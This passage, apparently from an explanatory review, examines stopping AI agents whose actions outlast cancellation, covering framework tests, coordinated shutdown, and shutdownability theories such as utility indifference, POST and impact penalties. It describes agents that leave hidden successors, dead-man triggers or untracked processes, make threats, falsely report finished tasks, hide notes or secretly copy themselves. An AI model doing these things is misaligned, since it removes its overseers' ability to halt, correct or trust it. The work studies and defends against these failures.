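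The model is the easiest part to deal with. Perez points out that it only produces text, so the engineer can block the agent's actions by revoking the password of the program that carries them out or cutting that program's connection. Revoking the password can stop more than the Stop button does, because any helper or scheduled job that relies on the same password will also fail. But the midnight deletion will still run if it uses the old server's own administrator account.

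Joshi notes that if a harness checks for a stop order only once per step, one more tool can run after the order is given. Commands that are already running are harder to stop. When Joshi interrupted a 30-second command in a home-built harness, the message "aborted before completion" appeared at once, but in all three trials the command ran to the end and had its effect. An engineer who read that message would have had no reason to check whether the command was still running.

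Joshi's harness passed its tests for stopping helpers, but in those tests the harness had started the helpers itself. If the migration agent instead starts its helper by running a command on another machine, the harness may have a record of the command but not of the helper.

Later runs of an agent use the memory that earlier runs saved. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left coding agents to explore a simulated island for thirty hours. Every hour they reset the agent's session and the island, but kept its folder of notes and programs. When they later deleted the notes on a particular technique, the agent did worse at the task that required it. Removing a false belief that an agent had written down improved its performance. If the engineer restarts the migration agent the next morning with its old notes, it may resume the job she called off, unless she tells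 it not to.

### Who can stop which part

There may be no single person who can stop everything in the table. In Perez's analysis, an agent's developer, the organisation using it and the operator of the underlying computers can each stop only part of the system.

Perez compares stopping an agent to shutting down a chemical plant. Operators have to shut the plant down in a set order, because cutting the power at the wrong moment can cause the chemical release they wanted to prevent. He argues that a clean stop for an agent must also deal, one by one, with the tasks it has scheduled and the instructions it has sent.

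The law provides little help with this. Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stop requirements in only seven. Three of these, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, provide for stopping a system in operation. He finds that even laws that provide an effective halt don't address what the system has already done. In one of his hypothetical scenarios, an agent diverts electricity from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent doesn't restart the plants, which take days to recover.

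Perez also had two language models classify about 1,400 reported incidents of harm from AI. Nobody stopped the system in roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents he kept. Those incidents involve deepfakes and biased risk scores as well as agents, so the figure doesn't measure how often Stop buttons fail. More relevantly, where a stop would have been possible but didn't happen, the cases involving agents mostly lacked the technical means, while those involving information or economic harm mostly lacked someone with the legal authority to stop the system.

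### Coordinated shutdown

Lu proposes a procedure, called coordinated shutdown, for environments where people test AI agents. It depends on records of all the work that each agent starts or delegates and the permissions that the work uses. The agents can't alter these records. When someone orders a stop, a shutdown controller uses the records to cancel running and pending tasks, disable schedules and revoke access.

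If the agent has set a dead-man trigger, the controller has to disable it before stopping the agent. The controller also has to disable any saved instructions or settings that could restart the work.

A separate program, the independent verifier, then checks for running processes, pending tasks and remaining access. It can be less capable than the agent, because checking whether a copy command is still running is much easier than migrating a database. Before anyone restarts the agent, people review any saved state the new run will use.

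In the migration, this procedure would stop the copy command, the helper and the midnight deletion, and the engineer would read the agent's notes before reusing them.

The records may be incomplete, because a tool-using agent that can run any command can start a program that starts several others, and the harness may record only the first. Lu acknowledges that a shutdown may then have to interrupt unrelated work. For example, the engineer might have to suspend every scheduled job on the old server, including the nightly backup. Lu presents the procedure as a design and gives no measurements of how often it finds everything.

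### Effects that arrive after a cancellation

Many developers build harnesses with an agent framework, a library that includes functions for pausing, cancelling and timing out a run. In *Stop Means Stop*, Sajjad Khan tested whether these functions stop an agent's actions in six open-source frameworks.

The test programs used ordinary code in place of a language model. The code performed an action, such as a simulated payment, that left an entry in a log when it took effect. Khan decided in advance what would count as a failure. For cancellations and timeouts, a failure was an action that took effect after the program that had called the agent was told the run was over.

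| Framework | After a cancellation | After a timeout |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | The action can still take effect | The action can still take effect |
| LangGraph (JavaScript) | The action can still take effect | The action can still take effect |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | The action can still take effect | The action can still take effect |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | The action can still take effect | No late action |
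| OpenAI Agents SDK | The action can still take effect | No late action; the framework refuses to put a time limit on a tool it can't interrupt |
| CrewAI | The action can still take effect | The timeout message appears only after the action has taken effect |

In the five Python frameworks, the actions that happened after a cancellation came from tools running on a worker thread, a separate line of execution within the program. Cancelling the run made the rest of the program stop waiting for the thread but didn't stop the thread itself. When Khan rewrote the same tool in a form that Python can interrupt, three of the frameworks cancelled it cleanly (Khan didn't test the other two this way). JavaScript can't interrupt this kind of operation, so even the interruptible version took effect late. Whether Stop works can therefore depend on how the tool was written, which the engineer pressing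 it doesn't see.

Khan ran the same kind of test on Temporal, a system for running long jobs reliably. A task that sent Temporal no regular signal still took effect after it was cancelled. When the same task sent the signal, it stopped in time, because Temporal delivers cancellations in its replies. A program therefore has to keep signalling to learn that it should stop, whereas in a dead-man trigger a missing signal starts an action.

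A late cancellation does limited damage because only the action already under way goes through. Khan considers failures of approval gates more serious. An approval gate pauses an agent until a person allows or rejects an action, and five of the six frameworks have one. In all five, another action in the same step could go ahead during the pause. In 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, all 577 actions that shared a step with the gate did so.

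Suppose the migration agent asks permission to delete the old data and, in the same step, emails customers that the move is complete. The email goes out while the engineer is still reading the request. If she then rejects the deletion because the copies are bad, the customers have already received a false message.

Khan also connected four language models to LangGraph and gave them tasks that tended to produce this combination. An action took place during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. The rate was 44 per cent for GPT-4o, 19 per cent for Llama 3.3, 9 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and zero for a DeepSeek model. On a standard set of customer-service tasks written by others, the models usually took such actions one at a time, so the failure is probably much rarer in ordinary use.

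Khan found thirteen public reports of users running into similar failures, two of them about cancellation. In one, a LlamaIndex workflow ran to completion after its user had cancelled it or it had timed out. We can't calculate a failure rate from these reports because nobody knows how many runs went well.

### A repair, and what no repair can undo

Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a separate program that must approve each tool's action on the outside world immediately before it happens. Once someone cancels a run, SoundGate blocks all further actions from that run. A tool that is still working may continue its calculations, but it can't, for example, send a payment.

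SoundGate blocked every failure that Khan had measured in the six frameworks. In 1,200 runs with live models, no action got through during a pause. SoundGate added about a millisecond to each action on the customer-service tasks.

These results depend on every tool getting permission from SoundGate before it acts. If a developer forgets to connect a tool, it can act without permission and nobody may notice. Khan also tested a stricter arrangement in which the operating system blocks all network traffic from the tools except to SoundGate. A forgotten tool then fails with an error, so the developer can see that the connection is missing.

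If the engineer pressed Stop when one of the migration agent's tools was about to write more records, SoundGate could stop the tool. It would be less effective against the successors. SoundGate blocks actions from the cancelled run, so a helper with its own run could continue until the engineer cancelled that run too. The scheduled deletion would also go ahead unless SoundGate checked the job itself at midnight. SoundGate would have let the agent schedule the job at three in the afternoon because the agent's run was still active then.

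SoundGate also cannot reverse an action that it has already allowed. Khan gives the example of an approved payment that has reached the payment company, which has not yet replied. The engineer can arrange a refund, but that is a new action that somebody has to take after the agent has stopped. Nobody can take back an email that a customer has already read. The operator can prevent such lasting effects only by intervening before the agent acts.

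### Agents that left processes running

The test programs in *Stop Means Stop* performed whatever action Khan had written into them. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied processes that language-model agents started themselves. For two weeks, twenty researchers interacted with the agents and tried to make them fail. The agents ran around the clock, each on its own virtual machine, with email accounts, persistent storage and unrestricted ability to run commands. Some used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and others used the open-weight model Kimi K2.5.

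In some cases, the agents turned short requests into background processes with no end condition. Such a process keeps running after the conversation that prompted it, until someone finds and stops it or the machine shuts down.

A process that keeps running after an agent is shut down shows very little about the agent's motive. Programmers often write a loop that repeats a check every minute and forget to specify when it should end. An agent imitating ordinary code could do the same, and so could one that took the instruction "keep an eye on this" literally. An agent that wanted its work to survive a shutdown might produce an identical process.

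Other observations from the study suggest these agents were not planning far ahead. They ran on OpenClaw, an open-source harness that gives agents two ways to act without a new message from a person. It prompts the agent every 30 minutes to go through a checklist that the agent can edit, and it can run jobs at scheduled times. An agent with a long project could write its next steps into the checklist and keep working for days. Shapira and colleagues found that their agents rarely, if ever, did this without explicit instructions, and usually asked their owners what to do next, even when told to act autonomously.

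An agent trying to keep its work going would have had good reason to use these features. Both often malfunctioned during the study, which limits the evidence, but Shapira and colleagues didn't see agents use them this way even after repairs. The agents may also have lacked the skill, or a project worth continuing. Still, leaving stray processes while ignoring the scheduler looks more like carelessness than preparation for a shutdown.

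Several agents also reported finishing a task when the state of the machine showed they hadn't. An operator therefore can't rely on an agent's account of what it has left running. This is another reason to use Lu's independent verifier, whether the agent is deceptive or just mistaken.

### When the harness asks for notes

Sometimes an agent prepares for an interruption because its harness prompts it to. When a conversation grows too long for the model, OpenClaw replaces part of it with a summary, but first prompts the agent to save important information to its memory files. The island experiment also gave each agent files for recording events and useful techniques, which the next hour's session could read.

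These notes can carry a plan from one session to the next, but writing them is part of the job. The harness's prompt is a simpler explanation for the notes than a motive to survive the reset, though an observer who saw only the files might infer that motive.

The notes that Apollo Research found in its tests of Claude Opus 4 were more worrying than ordinary saved notes because of their content and the attempt to hide them. Openly written notes also carry a risk. OpenClaw agents, for example, can edit their own operating instructions, so a mistaken instruction saved today can affect every later session until someone corrects it.

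### Two incidents from July 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had published a software package during a misconfigured cybersecurity test, and that the package had run on 15 systems. A package is code that other people's computers can download and run, often automatically. Once a computer has done so, ending the model's run has no effect on that computer. Withdrawing the package prevents only new downloads, so each owner has to deal with the copies already installed.

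The package is a clear example of a lasting effect, but poor evidence that the model was trying to produce one. Because of the misconfiguration, a test exercise could affect real systems even if the model had not planned for anything to outlast the test.

Perez recounts that in the same month, about 700 OpenAI agents in another cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing its source, and four days later OpenAI traced it to its own agents.

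### Telling a plan from an accident

Khan's test programs contained no model that could have intended anything, but their actions still took effect after a cancellation, so the fact that something kept running is not enough to infer an intention.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how weak this evidence can be. Suppose that one agent in a hundred prepares for a halt. Those agents leave a process running in 90 per cent of their runs, and the other agents do so by accident in 30 per cent. If the engineer finds a leftover process, the probability that its agent was preparing for a halt is

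0.01 × 0.9 / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.3) ≈ 0.03

Finding the process triples the probability that the agent was preparing for a halt, but only from 1 to 3 per cent. Now suppose that agents preparing for a halt give misleading names to half of the processes they leave, while other agents do so one time in a hundred. If the process has a misleading name, the probability rises to about 60 per cent, so in this example the name is much stronger evidence than the process itself.

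Better engineering would also make leftover processes easier to interpret. If repairs to the frameworks cut the rate of accidental leftovers from 30 per cent to 1 per cent, finding a leftover process would raise the probability that the agent left it deliberately to about 48 per cent, even without any sign of concealment.

The engineer should first check the conversation and the harness's instructions for a request to leave the job running, since some tasks require this. If nobody asked, she can check whether the agent could have done the work just as easily in a way that ended with its run. An agent that takes extra steps to detach a job from its session, and gives the job a separate password, has put some effort into making it last. But engineers also detach long jobs to protect them from dropped connections, so this isn't conclusive.

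Timing can also help show whether a planned halt led the agent to start the helper. If the agent started the helper at noon and first learned of the halt at four, the halt can't be the reason. If it started the helper just after reading that the engineer would stop it at five, the halt is a plausible reason, though the agent might have started one anyway. Only a controlled comparison, in which the agent does the same task without expecting a halt, can show whether the halt made the difference.

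The engineer can also ask the agent to list everything it has left running and shut it all down. She can then compare its answers with the machine's records. An agent that had forgotten about a process should stop it when she points it out. In the simulation by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro's secret copy is much stronger evidence of an aim to persist than its original backup, because the model made the copy knowing that the operator wanted the backup gone.

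## What designs for shutdownable agents do about lasting effects

Designers could try to build an agent that has no reason to leave anything behind, instead of inspecting what it has left. Some of the proposals below aim for agents that accept shutdown, and others for agents that change the world as little as possible. Each can be judged on whether it removes the agent's reason to hurry, its reason to leave a successor, and its reason to set a trigger.

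### Utility indifference

Stuart Armstrong proposed utility indifference in 2010, and Soares and colleagues analysed a version of it in their three-step model. Because of the formula for its compensation, the agent makes its first decision as if no shutdown order will come.

Let *a* be whatever the agent does before the engineer decides. N(a) is the value it then expects from carrying on normally. S(a) is the value it expects from shutting down, on a separate measure of how well the shutdown goes. The agent's expected utility is

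N(a) if no order comes

S(a) + [N(a) − S(a)] if an order comes

The term in square brackets is the compensation. If p is the probability of an order, the total is

(1 − p) × N(a) + p × [S(a) + N(a) − S(a)] = N(a)

Both p and S(a) have dropped out. Without p, the agent gains nothing by making a shutdown order more or less likely, which is what the designers wanted. But S(a) was the only term that reflected how well a shutdown would go, so the agent also ignores this when it chooses *a*.

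In the midnight deletion example, the agent can schedule the deletion on the old server or wait and delete the data itself, which is slightly less convenient. If a shutdown order comes before midnight, the agent has no chance to cancel a scheduled deletion.

| | Scheduled job | Deletion by the agent itself |
|---|---|---|
| Value if no order comes, N(a) | 100 | 99 |
| Value of the shutdown, S(a) | −50 | 0 |
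| Compensation | 150 | 99 |
| Total if an order comes | 100 | 99 |

The agent schedules the job. It gets more compensation the worse it makes the shutdown, so nothing corrects what it does before the button is pressed. Under causal indifference, which adds the two scores without compensation, the scheduled job would total 50 and the agent's own deletion would total 99.

Utility indifference is better at preventing haste. In the earlier example, an ordinary agent skipped its checks once the hazard rate passed 6.7 per cent per step. An indifferent agent values the careful plan at 100 and the hasty one at 50 whatever the hazard rate, because it plans as if no shutdown order will come. But for the same reason, it doesn't prepare for an interruption. Thornley objects that such agents make long-term investments even when they will almost certainly be shut down before the investments pay off. For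 example, the migration agent might switch the company's applications to a half-filled server an hour before the engineer is due to stop it.

An indifferent agent also has no reason to build a successor as insurance against a stop order. If building the successor uses resources worth 10 units of utility, and the successor does nothing unless the agent stops, then building it lowers N(a) from 100 to 90. The agent can still have a reason to build a helper that speeds up its work, and it doesn't care whether that helper obeys stop orders.

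A threat would gain the agent nothing, since it has no stake in whether the engineer presses the button. But the agent is compensated only when it is ordered to shut down, not when it crashes. If there is a 5 per cent chance of a crash, an idle helper that would then do work worth 60 points is worth 3 points to the agent, and it might take only 1 point to set up. The simplest such helper starts whenever the agent goes quiet, so it would also start after the agent obeyed a shutdown order. Making the helper distinguish a shutdown from a crash takes effort that does not increase N(a).

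### Preferences only between runs of the same length

Thornley's second theorem assumed that the agent can rank every pair of prospects. His own proposal drops that assumption. He wants to train agents to satisfy a condition called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. Under POST:

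1. the agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, and
2. it has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

Having no preference between two trajectories means here that the agent picks one at random, even if one of them is made better. So the migration agent prefers a finished migration to a half-finished one when both runs last ten hours, but it has no preference between a ten-hour run that finishes the job and a five-hour run that doesn't.

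Thornley argues that a capable agent gives some probability to being stopped at each possible time, whatever it does, because an agent that ruled a time out completely could never learn from evidence that it was wrong. The agent's options therefore differ in how likely each shutdown time is, and in what the agent gets if it is stopped then. It never faces a choice between certain shutdown times, where it might choose at random whether to block the Stop button.

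He then argues that a competent agent won't give anything up to shift probability between outcomes when it has no preference among them. In his example, an ice cream shop spins a wheel to choose your free flavour. If you have no preference, you won't pay the server a dollar to bias the wheel. He calls the corresponding condition for shutdown Neutrality, which means that the agent never gives anything up to shift probability between different lengths of time before shutdown.

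Suppose an agent cares only about making paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it makes 1 paperclip in the first step and has a 10 per cent chance of a second step, in which it would make 2 more. If it resists, it loses the first paperclip but has a 90 per cent chance of the second step. An ordinary maximiser resists, because it expects 1.8 paperclips that way and only 1.2 if it allows shutdown. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each possible length of the run. Allowing shutdown gives 1 paperclip rather than 0 if the run lasts one step, and 3 rather than 2 if it lasts two, so the neutral agent allows it. Thornley expects nearly all resistance to follow this pattern, since resisting always uses up some time, energy or computing power.

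Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards shutdownable agents*, report some early evidence that training can move agents in this direction.

### Exploit or Invest

Neutrality doesn't determine which option the agent picks when one is better if the run is short and the other is better if it is long. Thornley derives a stronger condition for those cases, Neutrality+, using some further assumptions about consistent choice. Under Neutrality+, the agent calculates each option's expected utility at each possible run length, adds these up without weighting them by how likely each length is, and picks the option with the highest total.

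His example is an agent whose goal is to increase its user's bank balance. It can choose Exploit, which earns $1 at the first step and nothing at the second, or Invest, which earns nothing at the first step and $3 at the second. The engineer may shut the agent down after either step.

| | Balance if stopped after one step | Balance if stopped after two steps | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 1 | 1 | 2 |
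| Invest | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The agent invests. Thornley sets the chance of early shutdown at 1 per cent, but the agent doesn't use that probability in its calculation, so it would also invest if the chance were 99 per cent. An ordinary maximiser would then choose Exploit, because it would expect $1 from Exploit and 3 cents from Invest. It would switch from Invest to Exploit once the chance of early shutdown rose above two in three.

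The agent at 99 per cent is making the kind of doomed investment that Thornley criticizes in utility indifference. His answer is that designers can choose how much utility a dollar earned in a short run carries relative to a dollar earned in a long one, by training the agent to be indifferent between particular gambles. If they want it to act as though short runs were half as likely as long ones, they make a dollar in a short run count for half as much. They can imitate any set of probabilities this way. If they weight the short run heavily enough, the agent chooses Exploit.

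A Neutrality+ agent can still be hasty. Suppose the engineer could stop the migration agent after any number of steps from 1 to 20, and the agent weighs every length equally. Deleting the old data immediately yields 50 at all 20 lengths, for a total of 1,000. The careful plan takes ten steps, so it yields 100 at each of the 11 lengths from 10 to 20, for a total of 1,100, and the agent runs its checks. If the longest possible run is 15 steps, immediate deletion totals 750 and the careful plan 600, so the agent deletes at once. But the agent won't change its plan because it has read that the engineer means to stop it at step five, since that news alters only the probabilities, which it ignores. This removes front-loading, and any haste that remains comes from how the designers trained the agent.

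### Whether a neutral agent leaves a successor

Thornley's trajectories end at shutdown. In his paperclip examples, everything the agent values also happens by then, but POST doesn't require that. His only restriction on preferences between same-length trajectories is that resisting shutdown should almost always require the agent to give up something it values. His money-making agent prefers whichever trajectory results in a larger bank balance, which could mean the balance on the day of shutdown or a month later.

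The date matters a great deal for successors, though the argument here is an inference from Thornley's conditions, not one of his results. Suppose the earlier agent, which values a finished task at 100 and an unfinished one at nothing, also counts work done after the halt. Creating a successor lowers its payoff by 10, but the successor does work worth 60 if the engineer stops the agent midway. Hiding the successor lowers the payoff by another 5.

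| | Engineer stops the agent midway | Agent runs to the end | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No successor | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Successor that nobody tries to stop | 50 | 90 | 140 |
| Visible successor, which the engineer also stops | −10 | 90 | 80 |
| Hidden successor, which she doesn't find | 45 | 85 | 130 |

The agent builds the successor however unlikely a halt is, whereas an ordinary maximiser would build it only if the chance of a halt were above one in six. Designers could prevent the agent from building it by giving the interrupted run less than a sixth of the total weight. If the successor also speeds up the work while the agent is running, building it is better at both lengths, and plain Neutrality is enough to make the agent do so. None of this violates POST, because the agent has left the chance of each length unchanged and has improved what it gets in one of them.

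Thornley could reply with his argument from copying, but it covers exact copies of a neutral agent, not scripts. He also expects neutral agents to create successors openly, since they won't spend anything on concealment that only delays their own shutdown. But in the table above, the hidden successor is worth more conditional on the engineer stopping the agent midway, so a Neutrality+ agent will spend the extra 5.

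The best reply is to extend POST by training the agent to value only what happens before shutdown. The agent then has no reason to leave a successor, but it also has no reason to clean up after itself. Connecting a helper to the Stop button takes a little effort and gains the agent nothing, however long it runs before shutdown, so a neutral agent will skip this step unless it prefers to clean up for some other reason.

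Thornley uses a coin toss to show that even an agent that values nothing after shutdown may build a machine to resist shutdown on its behalf. The agent earns $1 in each of its first two steps, and it will learn from the coin whether a third step would bring it $3 or nothing. By default, if the third step would bring $3, the agent is usually shut down before taking it. The agent can build a robot in advance that resists shutdown in that case.

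| | Chance of a long run that earns nothing more | Chance of a short run | Chance of a long run that earns $3 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't interfere | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Build the robot | 50% | 10% | 40% |

The agent earns $2 in a short run whatever it does. In a long run it averages $2.50 without the robot and $3.33 with it, because the robot causes more of the lucky cases to be long runs. Under Neutrality+, the agent ignores how likely a long run is but still considers the average within long runs, so it builds the robot.

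Soares and colleagues had described the same weakness, called managing the news, in utility indifference. Thornley thinks it will seldom matter. The agent has to be able to commit itself before it hears the news, because afterwards Neutrality stops it from resisting. The commitment also has a cost, which in this example counts once at each length, so the robot isn't worth building if it costs more than about 42 cents. But for a tool-using agent, writing a few lines of script that act on a condition may take very little effort.

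*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models shutdown as an assistance game, in which a machine tries to satisfy the preferences that a human signals to it. Each option pairs an ordinary act with a yes-or-no variable for shutdown, and the human sends the shutdown instruction along with information about her preferences. One of the paper's conditions is that preferences over acts and preferences over shutdown shouldn't depend on each other. Lasting effects seem to make that condition harder to meet. For example, the engineer prefers the fastest helper if she wants the migration to continue, but a helper that stops if she wants the migration to stop.

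### Triggers and the neutral agent

Neutrality rules out most threats. Setting a trigger and telling the engineer about it takes effort, and a neutral agent won't spend effort just to lower the chance of a halt. Like any other successor, an idle helper that takes over after the halt appeals to the agent only if the agent values what happens later.

Crashes are again an exception. Thornley wants neutral agents to protect themselves from ordinary accidents, so he suggests defining shutdown as the receipt of a particular signal. In his example, a rubbish-collecting robot can cross a busy road at once, with an even chance of being hit, or wait a step for a gap. Either way, it will receive the shutdown signal at the fifth step. Crossing at once has an expected utility of 2 and waiting has 3, so the robot waits. By the same reasoning, the migration agent may spend resources on a watchdog that restarts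 its work after a crash, and perhaps after a shutdown order too.

### Work or Steal

An agent that ignores the chance of shutdown does so even when its own behaviour raises that chance. In Thornley's example, another money-making agent can work or steal. Working earns $1 and carries a 1 per cent risk of shutdown at the next step. Stealing earns $2 but makes shutdown 99 per cent likely. If the agent is not shut down, it earns another $100 either way.

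An agent that maximised the expected balance would work, since working yields $100 on average and stealing yields $3. The neutral agent steals because it compares the two options separately for each run length, and stealing yields more in both cases. In a short run it yields $2 rather than $1, and in a long run $102 rather than $101.

Thornley calls this recklessness and accepts it as a drawback, but he offers three mitigating points. Any agent that isn't perfectly aligned will sometimes do things we dislike. This one at least lets us shut it down afterwards. We can then retrain it to care about the law, so that stealing is worth 0 to it at the first step and it chooses to work instead. He argues that designers need to get only POST right at the first attempt, and can correct everything else by trial and error.

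Retraining is a good answer when the damage ends with the run or somebody can repair it, but a weaker one when the effects last. If the migration agent purges the backups to save a minute, retraining protects the next company's data but doesn't recover this one's. The threat of shutdown would give an ordinary agent a reason not to purge them, but it doesn't deter a neutral agent. Its designers have to give it preferences against every irreversible act they fear beforehand, or block those acts in the harness.

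### Goals with an end date

Designers could instead limit how far into the future the agent's goal extends, without changing its attitude to shutdown. As in the earlier examples, an agent whose goal gives no weight to anything after shutdown has no reason to leave behind a successor or an idle helper, but it may still hurry or make threats.

Ending the agent's goal on a fixed date gives weaker protection. An agent whose goal ends on Monday, and which expects to be shut down on Friday, still cares about what happens over the weekend. It may leave a helper to cover those days, and it has no reason to make the helper stop on Monday. It also has no reason to do work that helps only after Monday. For example, if it values the state of a database on Monday, it gains nothing from running checks that would reveal errors only on Tuesday.

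*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) combines an end date with a physical barrier. The agent sits in a sealed room with its operator, and all its rewards arrive within an episode that ends when the operator opens the door. By the time its actions can affect the outside world, there are no more rewards to gain. This design suits an agent that answers questions, but the migration agent has to change the company's servers during the run, so it can't be sealed off in this way.

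### Impact penalties

An impact penalty charges the agent for changing the world, roughly as follows:

score = value of the task − λ × (difference between the world and a baseline)

The number λ determines how heavily impact counts. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) use a large number of measurements to compare the world in which the agent is switched on with a baseline world in which nobody switched it on.

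*Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) proposes penalizing an agent for making states of the world harder to reach. For every possible state, the method compares how easily the agent could reach it from the baseline with how easily it can reach it now. The penalty is the average loss, and gains don't cancel losses. Suppose there are ten states, all fully reachable while the old data exists. Permanently deleting the data puts three of them out of reach, so the penalty is 0.3. A deletion that the server can reverse for a week incurs almost no penalty. This difference discourages the agent from purging the backups.

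*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2020) uses a related measure, attainable utility preservation. It gives the agent a set of extra goals and penalizes any action that changes how well the agent could achieve them, for better or worse. In one of the paper's small grid worlds, the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise soon stop it. Doing so would have greatly increased how well it could achieve the extra goals, so the penalty on gains led it to leave the switch alone.

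A small penalty may not stop an agent from hurrying. At a hazard rate of 10 per cent, the hasty deletion was worth 50 and the careful plan 34.9. A penalty of 20 for deleting the data applies to both plans and reduces these values to 30 and 27.9, so the agent still hurries. The penalty does raise the hazard rate at which the agent starts to hurry, from 6.7 to 9.3 per cent. A penalty between 50 and 100 would end the haste, because a careful deletion would still be worth doing and a rushed one would not. With a penalty above 100, the agent would never delete the data. Designers would need to know these values approximately to choose a penalty that works.

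### Baselines and delayed effects

A penalty that looks only at the present state of the world misses the midnight deletion. When the agent schedules the deletion at three in the afternoon, the world differs from the baseline only by a line in a file, and by midnight the agent has stopped and the penalty is no longer being calculated. Krakovna and colleagues deal with delayed effects by comparing two predicted futures: one in which the agent acts now and then does nothing more, and one in which it does nothing from now on. The first future is very close to one in which somebody halts the agent after it acts, so the comparison penalizes the agent for the deletion as soon as it schedules it. The comparison would also detect a dead-man trigger, which fires in the first future and doesn't exist in the second.

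What the agent does next depends on the choice of baseline. Suppose the agent has already scheduled the deletion, and the engineer might change her mind about it.

| Baseline | The scheduled deletion | Unwanted side effect |
|---|---|---|
| The world as it was at the start | The agent gains by cancelling it | The agent also gains by preventing other people's changes, such as new customer orders |
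| The world if the agent had never acted | The agent gains by cancelling it | The agent also gains by undoing its successes once it has the credit for them |
| The world if the agent does nothing from now on | Cancelling it counts as a new impact | The agent has no reason to repair damage it has already set in motion |

Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the middle row with a vase on a conveyor belt. The agent earns a reward for lifting the vase off before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so the agent puts it back on the belt after collecting the reward. The last baseline avoids this, but it would penalize the migration agent for cleaning up after itself, which the engineer wants it to do before a shutdown.

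### Helpers that escape the penalty

Another weakness of these penalties is that an agent can gain by building a subagent, as Armstrong showed in a 2020 series of posts, *Subagents and impact measures*. The penalties track what the agent itself can reach or achieve, comparing the future in which it acts with the one in which it does nothing. Once a subagent exists, it keeps working in both futures, so its work cancels out. The subagent can also restrict the agent, which keeps the agent's own abilities close to the baseline while the subagent acts freely. The agent may be penalized once, when it creates the subagent, but that penalty is only as accurate as its prediction of what the subagent will do.

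Measuring the agent's own abilities is an odd way to penalize effects that last after a halt, because a halted agent can't act. At that point it matters whether the engineer can still recover the old data, so a penalty aimed at lasting effects would do better to measure what she can still do.

The main difficulty is that the company wants the agent to produce some lasting effects. A penalty strong enough to prevent an unwanted helper may also prevent the nightly backup. Designers can exempt the effects they want, but then they have to list them, which is much of the work that a general penalty was supposed to save. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest a way to allow one large effect, using the example of an asteroid heading for Earth. Two agents each supply one coordinate for the laser that will deflect it, and each plans as though the other's coordinate will be wrong. Neither agent therefore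 expects to have any impact, but the laser deflects the asteroid because both coordinates are right. It is hard to see how to divide a task like a database migration in this way.

### Abortable plans

Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of an abortable plan, which he described on the website Arbital in the mid-2010s, fits this kind of work better. A plan is abortable if people can undo it, or can switch it at any point to having little further impact. In his example, an AI builds nanomachines that can quietly self-destruct, as can any machines they build.

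The baseline here is the world at the moment of the shutdown order. The agent may change the company's servers as much as the job requires, as long as the changes stop when the engineer gives the order. The helper must stop on the same order, and the midnight job must check for a cancellation before it runs. A dead-man trigger that acts after an order is ruled out entirely because the order sets it off.

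Requiring only "little further impact" after a shutdown order doesn't stop an agent from rushing to finish before the order arrives. If the agent deletes the old data at four and receives the order at five, it has nothing left to abort. Only the stronger requirement that people can undo the plan prevents this, but it also rules out any permanent deletion, including the one the company wants. A sensible compromise would be for the agent to leave the irreversible step until last and ask the engineer before taking it.

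Yudkowsky describes a property that plans should have but gives no method for training an agent to look for such plans. His proposal also faces the problem of measuring impact. As Soares and colleagues noted, stopping has an impact of its own when an agent has put up half a building.

### Shutdown-seeking agents

An agent whose only final goal is its own shutdown, as Goldstein and Robinson propose, has no use for a successor that carries on its task. How it treats everything else depends on how people get it to do work. If they promise to shut it down once a migration is finished, it has reason to finish quickly and to make a bad migration look complete. It could also threaten to cause damage unless they shut it down. If its goal is to *stay* off, it may leave something behind to prevent a restart. Designers could count only harmless shutdowns toward the goal, much as Gunter and colleagues'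 definition of safety allows for harmless shutdowns. That would give the agent a reason to clean up before it shuts down, provided someone can define "harmless".

### The cost in performance

Thorstad argues that designs like POST sacrifice too much performance, a loss he calls a safety tax. His example uses the kind of grid world in which Cullen and colleagues trained their agents. An agent collects coins in a run that lasts two steps, but it can press a button that adds three more steps. A conventionally trained agent often learns to press the button and collect both available coins. An agent trained for neutrality presses it only some of the time, because it aims for a mixture of short and long runs. Thorstad points out that the loss has no limit, because the neutral agent would behave the same way even if the longer run put a thousand coins within reach.

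He compares its reasoning to a bad argument for tax evasion: whether or not you go to jail, you would rather have kept the money, so you shouldn't pay. This reasoning fails because paying your taxes keeps you out of jail.

Thornley answers an objection of this form with a case from the philosopher James Joyce. A shady character offers to protect your parked car for $10. You should pay, because you would rather lose $10 than have your windscreen smashed. But a POST-agent has no preference between a long run and a short one, so it makes no mistake by its own standards.

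This means the agent is not irrational, but Thorstad's objection is that its users would prefer the coins. Thorstad acknowledges that Cullen and colleagues know their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary one. Their measure scores an agent against the best it could have done in a run of the same length, so an agent that collects one coin in a short run can get the maximum score.

How much less useful a neutral agent is than an ordinary one depends on who controls the length of a run. Thornley's agents can still make long investments, and when people decide how long an agent works, they can give it more time whenever they want more coins. The neutral agent is less useful when it could have usefully extended its own run, for example by spending a minute asking the engineer for another hour. It is also less useful in cases like Work or Steal, where, by Thornley's numbers, the user's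 expected income is $3 with a neutral agent and $100 with an ordinary one.

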